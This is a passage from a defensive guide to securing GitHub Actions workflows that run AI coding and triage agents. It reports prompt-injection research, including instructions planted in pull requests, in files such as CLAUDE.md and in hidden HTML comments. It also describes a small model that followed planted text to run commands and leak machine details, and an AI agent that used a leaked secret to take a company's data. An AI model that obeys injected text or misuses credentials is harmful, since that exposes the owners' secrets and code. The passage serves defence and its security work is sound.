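They also tested defences against the nine attacks that arrive through pull requests, along with five ordinary review tasks.

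| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 | Attacks that still succeeded, of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 9 |
| Don't leave the job's token on the runner | 5 | 6 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 4 | 5 |
| Remove Markdown files before the agent starts | 4 | 3 |
| These three together | 4 | 2 |
| Run only for trusted authors | 4 | 0 |
| All of the above | 3 | 0 |
| Let the agent comment but not merge | 4 | 9 |

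The setting in the second row, `persist-credentials: false`, takes one line and had no downside in these tests. Every job that fetches code for an agent should use it, unless a later step needs to push.

The defense in the last row didn't stop the agent from giving misleading reviews or leaking tokens, but the agent could no longer merge the pull request by itself, so a person had a chance to notice the flaw. Running the agent only for trusted authors stopped all nine attacks because every one came from an outsider. That restriction wouldn't stop a trusted contributor's hijacked agent, and it leaves out the outsiders whose pull requests most need a review.

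One attack's only effect was to add about $1.11 per pull request to the owner's model bill. Of the defences in the table, only the limit to trusted authors stopped it.

#### Configuration files from the pull request

Removing Markdown files helped because many agents read the project's instructions from a file such as `CLAUDE.md` or `AGENTS.md`. If a job fetches a pull request before starting the agent, the pull request can supply this file, and the agent then treats a stranger's text as the owner's instructions. The attack on the Gemini key succeeded in all five runs on each of three Gemini models when the text was in such a file, and in none when the same text was in the pull request's description.

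Newer models don't reliably solve this. In these tests, the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models resisted both attacks through configuration files, but the newest Gemini model followed the instructions in both. All three companies have since released newer models. Five runs are also too few to rule out a substantial risk, since Isbarov and colleagues calculate that no successes in five runs is compatible with a success rate of up to 43%.

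Agents also read instructions from other types of files, and their makers keep adding new ones. A team should load the agent's instructions from `main`, where reviewers have approved them, rather than rely on a list of files to remove.

Simulated tests would have missed many of these problems. Isbarov and colleagues compared three existing simulators with the real runs, in which 14 attack attempts succeeded. The best simulator missed ten of the 14 and the other two missed all of them, largely because a simulated runner has no leftover token to steal.

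### How often people plant instructions on GitHub

GitInject shows what can happen in a test, but it doesn't measure how often anyone tries such an attack. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) examines 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments on GitHub, including every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026. It looks for text in HTML comments, which GitHub doesn't display on the page but which an agent usually receives.

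About 4.9 million items contained hidden text. Two language models narrowed these to 13,141, and Nakibly and Babo removed text that came from the projects' own templates and checked the rest by hand. This left 2,281 items with text aimed at AI agents, in 435 repositories. Only 43 were attacks on someone else's agent, or about one in every 3.3 million items searched. The count leaves out instructions in plain sight, such as the issue title that Khan used, so the total number of attacks is higher.

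The attacks were rare, but 24 of the 43 were aimed at an agent that the project's maintainers ran, most often one that sorted issues. Nineteen of the 43 tried to steal secrets, 16 tried to get the agent to do something else for the attacker, and eight tried to change its verdict. In nine cases, the text named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker had probably read the workflow first.

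Nakibly and Babo replayed the attacks on five current models with simulated tools. Four models followed none of the attacks. OpenAI's `gpt-5.6-luna`, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight, one only in part. In four of these cases, it ran commands or sent out details of the machine, which it couldn't have done without a shell. In the other four, it applied the wrong labels, which matters only if a label triggers another action.

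We can't predict from these results how often real attacks succeed, because each model gave only one response and the prompts only resembled those of the real projects. But teams often choose a small, fast model to sort issues, since it has to run on every new one. Giving that agent no secrets and no shell takes little effort, so it is worth doing even for a project that nobody is likely to attack.

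#### Comments as a channel between jobs

Two thirds of the findings were notes that projects had left for their own agents, rather than attacks or warnings. For example, one agent might claim a task in a hidden comment so that other agents leave it alone. Nakibly and Babo found 47 such notes, in ten projects, that recorded an approval, readiness to merge or a skipped check.

Anyone who can comment can write the same note. If a release job acts on it without checking who wrote it, the comment thread gives strangers another way to reach the credentials. Nakibly and Babo didn't check whether the projects verify the note's author, and they found no attack that copied a project's real notes. For anything that grants permission, they recommend a label or check result that only maintainers can set.

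Removing all HTML comments stopped every previously successful attack in the replay, but it would also remove notes that projects rely on. Nakibly and Babo therefore suggest removing only the comments that outsiders write.

### A read-only agent and a second job that writes

A team can keep an agent's useful output without giving it any write access. The agent reads the material and proposes a change in a fixed form. A second job, which contains no model, checks the proposal and carries it out with one narrow permission. Text that misleads the agent can then change the proposal but not what the second job can do.

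GitHub Agentic Workflows is built on this pattern. Developers describe a task in plain language in a Markdown file, and the tool turns it into an ordinary GitHub workflow. It has been generally available since 28 October 2026 for every repository on github.com, on the Free, Team and Enterprise plans, as Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*, reports. A simplified example from GitHub has four jobs:

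| Job | Permission | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | None listed | Check that the run is authorised and clean up the input |
| Agent | `contents: read` | Look for risky changes in the project's dependencies |
| Detection | None | Look for malicious content in the agent's output |
| Comment | `issues: write` | Post the result |

GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) assumes that the agent will try to read and write things it shouldn't and misuse the channels it has. The design therefore keeps secrets away from the agent and holds back its changes until other steps have checked them. The agent also runs in a container behind a firewall, as GitHub (2026) explained when the public preview began in June.

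The detection job is the least certain part because GitHub uses an agent for it. Nakibly and Babo's results suggest caution, although their task was different. Their stronger model labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but only 32 of them were, and it gave 11 real attacks another label. The limit on permissions still applies when the detection job misses something.

#### What the protections don't cover

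InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) warns that the protections don't cover write permissions that a team gives the agent directly, or custom jobs that the team adds. With direct write permission, the agent can make changes without the second job. A custom job has whatever permissions and secrets its author chose, and could pass the agent's text straight to a shell. Reviewers should therefore read the permissions in the generated workflow, not just the description of the task.

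A read-only agent can also leak what it reads. If it has access to private code and its output is posted as a free-text public comment, the comment can contain a whole file. Restricting the output limits how much can leak. For example, a label chosen from a list of three carries almost no information.

#### The same pattern for code changes

A coding agent can work this way too. The agent saves its change as a patch, a text file that lists the edited lines. A second job checks which files the patch changes, rejects any under `.github` or `scripts`, and pushes the rest to a branch under `agent/`. This second job mustn't run anything from the patch.

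The second job still needs `contents: write`, with all the powers that section 2 lists, but a fixed script controls how it uses them. This setup is slower because the agent has to wait for another job before it can see test results from GitHub. The delay seems worthwhile for an agent that reads strangers' issues. An agent that takes tasks only from the team gains less from the separation, since the rulesets already limit where it can push.

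### Lock the workflow's own dependencies

A job with narrow permissions can still run new code written by someone else, because most workflows use actions from other repositories. Pinning an action to a full commit SHA keeps that action's own code from changing, but any other actions it calls by tag can still change (section 6).

To close this gap, GitHub planned in its March roadmap to add a lockfile that records a commit SHA for every action a workflow uses, including those that other actions call. The feature was in public preview in October. Reviewers see dependency changes in the lockfile before they take effect.

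A lockfile doesn't pin files from a cache or programs that a script downloads during the job. If someone approves a malicious update, the lockfile pins that too. An agent can prepare lockfile updates, but a maintainer should approve them, so the lockfile needs the same code owners as the workflow files.

### A triage agent for the running example

Suppose the team in the running example now wants an agent that labels new issues. The coding agent shouldn't do this, because it would read strangers' text while holding a token that can push code. The team sets up a separate workflow instead:

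```
on: issue opened

job "suggest":
  permissions:  contents: read, issues: read
  environment:  triage-model
  agent tools:  read files and the issue, no shell
  output:       one word

job "label":
  needs:        suggest
  permissions:  issues: write
  steps:        stop unless the word is bug, feature or question
                add that label
```

The `triage-model` environment accepts only the `main` branch and holds only the language model key. The key should have a spending limit, because anyone can open issues. The `label` job compares the word with its list and never inserts it into a shell command.

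A stranger who misleads this agent can get the wrong label added to an issue. The job adds the label with `GITHUB_TOKEN`, so adding it doesn't trigger another workflow.

The team also checks its release workflow against the five channels. The build restores no cache and uses no artifacts from other runs. Both jobs run on GitHub's own machines, no other workflow starts them, and no nightly job can publish under the package's name. The triage agent therefore adds no identity to the four counted in section 6.

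## Test the configuration and keep it correct

The limits in the previous sections depend on about a dozen settings that several people can change. Reading the settings shows an owner what someone intended, but to find out what GitHub does, the owner has to use the agent's real token to try the actions the agent must not take.

A script should send these requests, because a language model may decline to send them. Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026) describes a test by GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked credentials. An agent searched a simulated repository containing nine planted credentials. It found eight in every run in which it investigated, but the model declined to use them. If the model never sends a request, the test can't show whether the server would have rejected it.

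### Prepare a dummy secret and three small workflows

The administrator of the running example stores a secret called `TEST_SECRET` in the `publish` environment. Its value is a random string that gives access to nothing. A maintainer then pushes a branch called `agent/refusal-test` with three workflows that start on a push to that branch:

- `probe-environment.yml` names the `publish` environment and reports whether `TEST_SECRET` is empty, without printing it.
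- `probe-repository.yml` does the same without naming an environment.
- `probe-actor.yml` prints one word. The administrator adds this file to the actor rule for releases, so only maintainers should be able to start it.

An empty result can also mean that someone mistyped the secret's name. The administrator should therefore copy `TEST_SECRET` to repository level once, confirm that `probe-repository.yml` finds it, and delete the copy.

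A maintainer also creates the tag `v0.0.0-test` on a commit from `main`. This starts the real release workflow, which should wait for a reviewer. The reviewer then rejects the job. On a plan without required reviewers, the package should stop in npm's staging queue, where a maintainer declines it. The fourth ruleset keeps the tag in place, so the team can reuse it in later tests.

### Actions that GitHub must refuse

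The script tries each of these with the agent's token, except in the tenth test, which uses a workflow job's own token.

| | Attempt | Expected result | If it succeeds, inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Push a commit to `main` | GitHub rejects the push | Status, targets and bypass lists of rulesets 1 and 2 |
| 2 | Push to a contributor's test branch | GitHub rejects the push | The excluded pattern in ruleset 1 |
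| 3 | Create the tag `v0.0.0-agent`, first with a push and then with a release | GitHub rejects both | Tag pattern and bypass list of ruleset 3 |
| 4 | Move `v0.0.0-test`, then delete it | GitHub rejects both | Ruleset 4 |
| 5 | Push an edited workflow file to `agent/refusal-test` | GitHub rejects the push | The App's `workflows` permission |
| 6 | Start `probe-environment.yml` with a harmless commit | The job fails before a reviewer gets a request | The environment's allowed branches and tags |
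| 7 | Start `probe-repository.yml` with the same commit | The job finds no secret | Repository and organisation secrets with that name |
| 8 | Start `probe-actor.yml` with the same commit | GitHub doesn't run it | The actor rule |
| 9 | Approve the agent's own pull request | GitHub returns an error | Which identity opened the pull request |
| 10 | Approve it from a workflow job | GitHub returns an error | The setting that lets workflows approve pull requests |
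| 11 | Merge an approved pull request | GitHub refuses the merge | Bypass list of ruleset 1 |
| 12 | Re-run a workflow, replace `TEST_SECRET`, edit a ruleset | GitHub refuses all three | The App's `actions`, `environments` and `administration` permissions |

A rejected push shows only that at least one control works. Ruleset 1 blocks the agent's push to `main`, so the first test may pass even if someone has disabled ruleset 2. A contributor should also try the same push. In Rule Insights, the team can expand each entry to see which rules failed (GitHub).

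A contributor should also re-run the maintainer's run of `probe-actor.yml`. This will show whether GitHub applies an actor rule to the person who re-runs a job or to the person who started it, which section 5 left open.

The tenth test needs a job whose token can write to pull requests. One such job is enough for each set of permissions, because GitHub sets the permissions of `GITHUB_TOKEN` for a whole workflow or job. *Granite* (2025) criticises this design because every step can use permissions that only other steps need. If a harmless script can approve the pull request, any third-party action in the same job could approve it too.

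### Actions that must still work

The team should test ordinary work in the same session:

- The agent pushes a new branch under `agent/`, opens a pull request, and reads the log of the tests that start.
- It pushes a correction and answers a reviewer's comment.
- A contributor pushes to their own branch and merges it after an approval.
- The other bot opens its usual pull request.
- A maintainer's release tag produces a request for approval, which `v0.0.0-test` has already shown.

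A test showing that the agent can't do something its job requires deserves as much attention as one showing that a forbidden action wasn't blocked. If the agent can't read its test results, for example, somebody will eventually lend it a login with broader access.

The team should go through both lists again after any change to the rules, the agent's App or the GitHub plan. It should also do this if the repository changes from public to private, because required reviewers aren't available for private repositories on the Team plan.

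### Introduce the rules without stopping work

GitHub enforces an active ruleset and ignores a disabled one. In a third status, Evaluate, it lets every action through and records which ones would have broken a rule (GitHub). GitHub documents this status for its Enterprise plan. *GitHub Branch Protection Rules vs. Rulesets* (Kaschimer, 2026) recommends Evaluate for every new ruleset.

The results appear in Rule Insights with an "evaluate" label, and the team can filter them by ruleset, branch, actor and time. Someone then has to decide what each failure means. If the agent tried to push outside its prefix, the rule correctly flagged the push. If the other bot pushed a version number to `main`, the team has to change the bot's routine before enforcing the rule. If a contributor pushed a small fix directly, a message to that person is probably enough.

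An empty page may mean that the target pattern matches no branch, or that everyone who pushed was exempt, because GitHub keeps no record for exempt identities. The trial should last until the team has published at least one release, since release jobs are the most likely to break. The old branch protection rules should stay on until then because a ruleset in Evaluate mode doesn't enforce its rules.

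If an organisation requires a certain workflow to pass, that workflow can block people from creating a repository, because it can't run while GitHub is still setting the repository up. According to GitHub, the workflow also doesn't run on events that the `GITHUB_TOKEN` triggers, so a bot's pull request may wait for a check that never starts.

Teams without Evaluate can first aim the ruleset at a spare branch such as `trial/main`, run the tests there, and then change the target.

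For the running example, this order protects the credential early and leaves the rule that affects the most people until later:

1. Give the agent its own App token.
2. Set up the `publish` environment, move to a new release credential, and revoke the old one.
3. Enforce the two tag rulesets.
4. Enforce the agent's branch boundary.
5. Enforce the rules on `main`.
6. Add the actor rule and move to trusted publishing.

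The team should run the matching tests after each step so it knows which change caused a problem. It should complete steps 2 and 3 on the same day, because between them the agent can still put a release tag on its own commit, and a reviewer is the only safeguard.

### Check for drift

Settings drift because people change them to solve urgent problems. For example, someone might add a bot to a bypass list to get a release out, and then nobody removes it. A scheduled program can catch most of these changes if it has an approved list to compare them with.

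| Change | What the program checks | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| New bypass entry | Each ruleset's bypass list against the approved one | A new member of a team that is already on the list |
| Ruleset no longer enforced | Any status other than active | A target pattern that someone has narrowed |
| New environment without a policy | Every environment's allowed branches and tags | A policy with a pattern that is too broad |
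| Repository secret that duplicates an environment secret | The names of secrets at each level | A copy under another name |
| Wider access for the agent | The App's permissions and repositories | A developer's login on the agent's machine |
| New route to publishing | Workflow files on `main` that name `publish` | Workflow files on other branches |

The program should report every new secret, whatever its name, to cover the gap in the fourth row. A person should also check npm's trusted publishing settings, because a second configuration there can undo the first.

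The bypass list needs some care because GitHub leaves it out of the file that administrators can download. A program can manage rulesets through GitHub's API, but it probably needs permission to edit a ruleset to see who can bypass it. Such a powerful credential belongs in an environment that the agent's jobs can't use. The tool Safe-settings keeps each ruleset's status and bypass list in a file. Reviewers can approve changes to that file as they approve code, provided the agent can't write to the repository that holds it.

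Ready-made scanners cover some items in the table. Xygeni's check reports rulesets that are disabled or left in Evaluate mode. Scorecards, an OpenSSF tool, checks token permissions and looks for unpinned actions whenever the repository changes. RunReveal, a log monitoring service, gives a faster warning. It fetches new rule results from GitHub every five minutes and records whether each rule passed, failed or was bypassed.

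The organisation's audit log shows who changed a setting and when. For example, the event `org.update_actions_secret` records a change to an organisation secret (GitHub). A team should set alerts for new administrators and for changes to secrets, rulesets, environments and App permissions. A monthly review can cover the rest, including the dashboard's list of the most active bypassers. Owners of many repositories can see which have the most bypasses and export the figures (GitHub).

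Dependabot doesn't send vulnerability alerts for actions that a workflow pins to a SHA, so teams that pin them need another way to learn about vulnerabilities. Dependabot's regular version updates help, as does GitHub's dependency graph, which lists known security advisories for the actions a repository uses.

#### How common bad settings are

Researchers have measured workflow files more thoroughly than the settings around them. *An Empirical Study of Complexity, Heterogeneity, and Compliance of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Abrokwah and Ghaleb, 2025) examined 27,863 files from 7,668 active public projects in Java, Python and C++ and found that many fell short of recommended practice, especially in permissions, time limits and SHA pinning. A file that sets no permissions may still be safe, because the repository's default may be read-only, but the file alone doesn't show this.

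No similar count seems to exist for bypass lists or environment policies. Outsiders generally can't see these settings, so a team can't compare itself with others and has to rely on its own tests.

### What the controls cost

#### Reviewers who approve by habit

The best measurement of approval habits comes from *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026). The study covers 11,429 reviews over about seven months by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from coding agents. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in the first half of each person's record to 36.8% in the second. Many of the other reviews contained only comments and were not rejections. The average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews.

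The approval rate for people's pull requests in the same repositories fell over the period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient towards everyone. The agents' pull requests didn't get smaller either. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, mainly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less.

Better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find less wrong with it. All four main agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. They acknowledge that rising approval would be rational if the agents had improved. The study shows that reviewers' behaviour changes with experience, but it doesn't show that they miss more faults.

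Evidence on permission prompts is more worrying, though it comes from a different situation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt didn't tell the user enough to decide. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever the script contains. These are reports of failures, so they can't show how often approval works.

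*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience may not simply make people careless. No good study seems to cover the approval that matters most here, a maintainer's decision to let a release job use an environment.

A team can still take precautions that require little effort. Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person inspect some changes after one reviewer has approved many in a row. The release request could also show the commit, whether it is on `main`, and what has changed since the last release, so the reviewer doesn't have to look them up. A team can test whether a reviewer is paying attention by occasionally tagging a harmless, unmerged commit and seeing whether the reviewer rejects it.

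A long record of approvals is not a good reason to remove the approval step. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

#### Releases that wait

In the running example, a maintainer who pushes a release tag needs one of the other three people in the `maintainers` team to approve the job. Suppose each answers within an hour half of the time, independently of the others. One release in eight then waits longer than an hour. If the team had only two people, half of the releases would wait that long. Adding a trusted reviewer is therefore a better way to reduce delays than turning off the approval requirement.

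Fixed delays are more controversial. InfoQ (2026) reports that Dependabot now waits three days before proposing a new version of a dependency, and that developers disagree about whether delays are the right tool.

#### Exceptions and missing features

Every exception should have an owner, a reason and an end date, recorded beside the approved settings. Kaschimer gives the example of a platform team that may push urgent fixes directly to `main`. Such an entry tends to stay in place after the emergency ends. If the bypass record shows that nobody has used it for three months, the team can remove it. An exempt entry leaves no such record, so someone has to ask whether it is still needed.

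People may work around rules that are too strict. ConSol's *Securing GitHub Actions with Native GitHub Controls* warns that this can happen when a team permits only actions on an explicit list. It suggests also permitting actions from GitHub and verified creators, all pinned to a full SHA.

In a private repository on GitHub's free plan, the first four tests will fail because there are no rulesets to block the attempted actions. The best solution is to publish from a second repository that the agent can't write to, and to keep the credentials out of the agent's repository.

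### When an agent misbehaves or its token leaks

An attacker can act much faster than an owner. In a case Microsoft disclosed in November 2026, an AI agent searched public GitHub, found a leaked secret and signed in to a company's cloud account. It began taking data five minutes after the search started, Help Net Security reports. It is unclear from this how long the secret had been public.

Owners take about 40 days on average to revoke an exposed secret manually, and roughly one exposed secret in five takes more than 90 days, according to October 2026 figures from GitHub reported in Help Net Security's *GitHub adds AI to catch passwords before a code push*. Some providers revoke a credential automatically when GitHub reports it.

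Many owners leave exposed credentials active. Truffle Security's *GitHub Repos Exposed 543,699 Credentials. Nobody Revoked Them* (2026) reports that 543,699 credentials in public repositories still worked in July 2026. Half had been public for at least 784 days. These figures are consistent with GitHub's average because they cover only credentials that nobody had revoked.

When something goes wrong, the team in the running example should work in this order:

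1. **Suspend the agent's App** and cancel the workflow runs it started. Running jobs have their own tokens, so suspending the App doesn't stop them.
2. **Save the evidence.** Copy the run logs, the commits and the audit log, which keeps push events for only seven days.
3. **Revoke the token.** If someone may have copied the App's private key, delete the key too.
4. **List every credential that the agent's jobs could reach**, and revoke each one before issuing its replacement.
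5. **Verify that the old credentials fail.**
6. **Look for what remains**, such as new tags, branches, caches, package versions, cloud identities and changes to trust policies.
7. **Run the refusal tests**, then restore the agent's access.

The private key in step 3 is easy to forget, but it works until someone deletes it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Hundreds of Leaked GitHub App Keys Still Authenticate* reports that GitGuardian found 4,802 leaked keys that appeared to belong to GitHub Apps, and that 474 of them still worked. Those 474 keys belonged to 440 Apps, 207 of which could write to private repositories.

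How many secrets the team has to replace in step 4 depends on the earlier limits. In the starting configuration, the team would have to replace every secret that the repository could use, including organisation secrets. In the finished configuration, the agent can't edit workflow files and no environment accepts its branches, so the team only has to replace the secrets that existing workflows give to jobs running the agent's code, and any that those jobs could find on a self-hosted runner or in a log. The team has to replace more if Rule Insights shows that the agent bypassed a rule, or if someone merged its code in the meantime.

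The team should replace these credentials even if the logs show no theft, since a script can send a secret elsewhere without printing anything. The team doesn't need to replace credentials if the agent only opened an unwanted pull request and there is no sign that outside text misled it or that anyone else had its token. In that case, the team can suspend the agent, fix the permission or rule that allowed the action, and test again.

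For step 5, someone has to keep the old credential until a test shows that the service rejects it. Cline's release credential stayed active because staff deleted the wrong token. Checking a list of active tokens isn't enough, and neither is one failed request. In the Microsoft case, several of the attacker's requests failed because they used the wrong version of the cloud service's interface, but the same secrets worked with the right version about 28 seconds later. The team should send the same harmless request with both the old and new credentials. They can treat the old one as revoked only if the service rejects it at sign-in and accepts the new one.

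The team saves the most time by listing in advance what each credential does, who owns it and where to revoke it. GitHub's security staff took nine months to clear more than 20,000 alerts about secrets in over 15,000 repositories (GitHub). A small team can rehearse the whole procedure in an afternoon. The test credential has to be one that the registry or cloud provider issued, because a random string such as `TEST_SECRET` can't be revoked.
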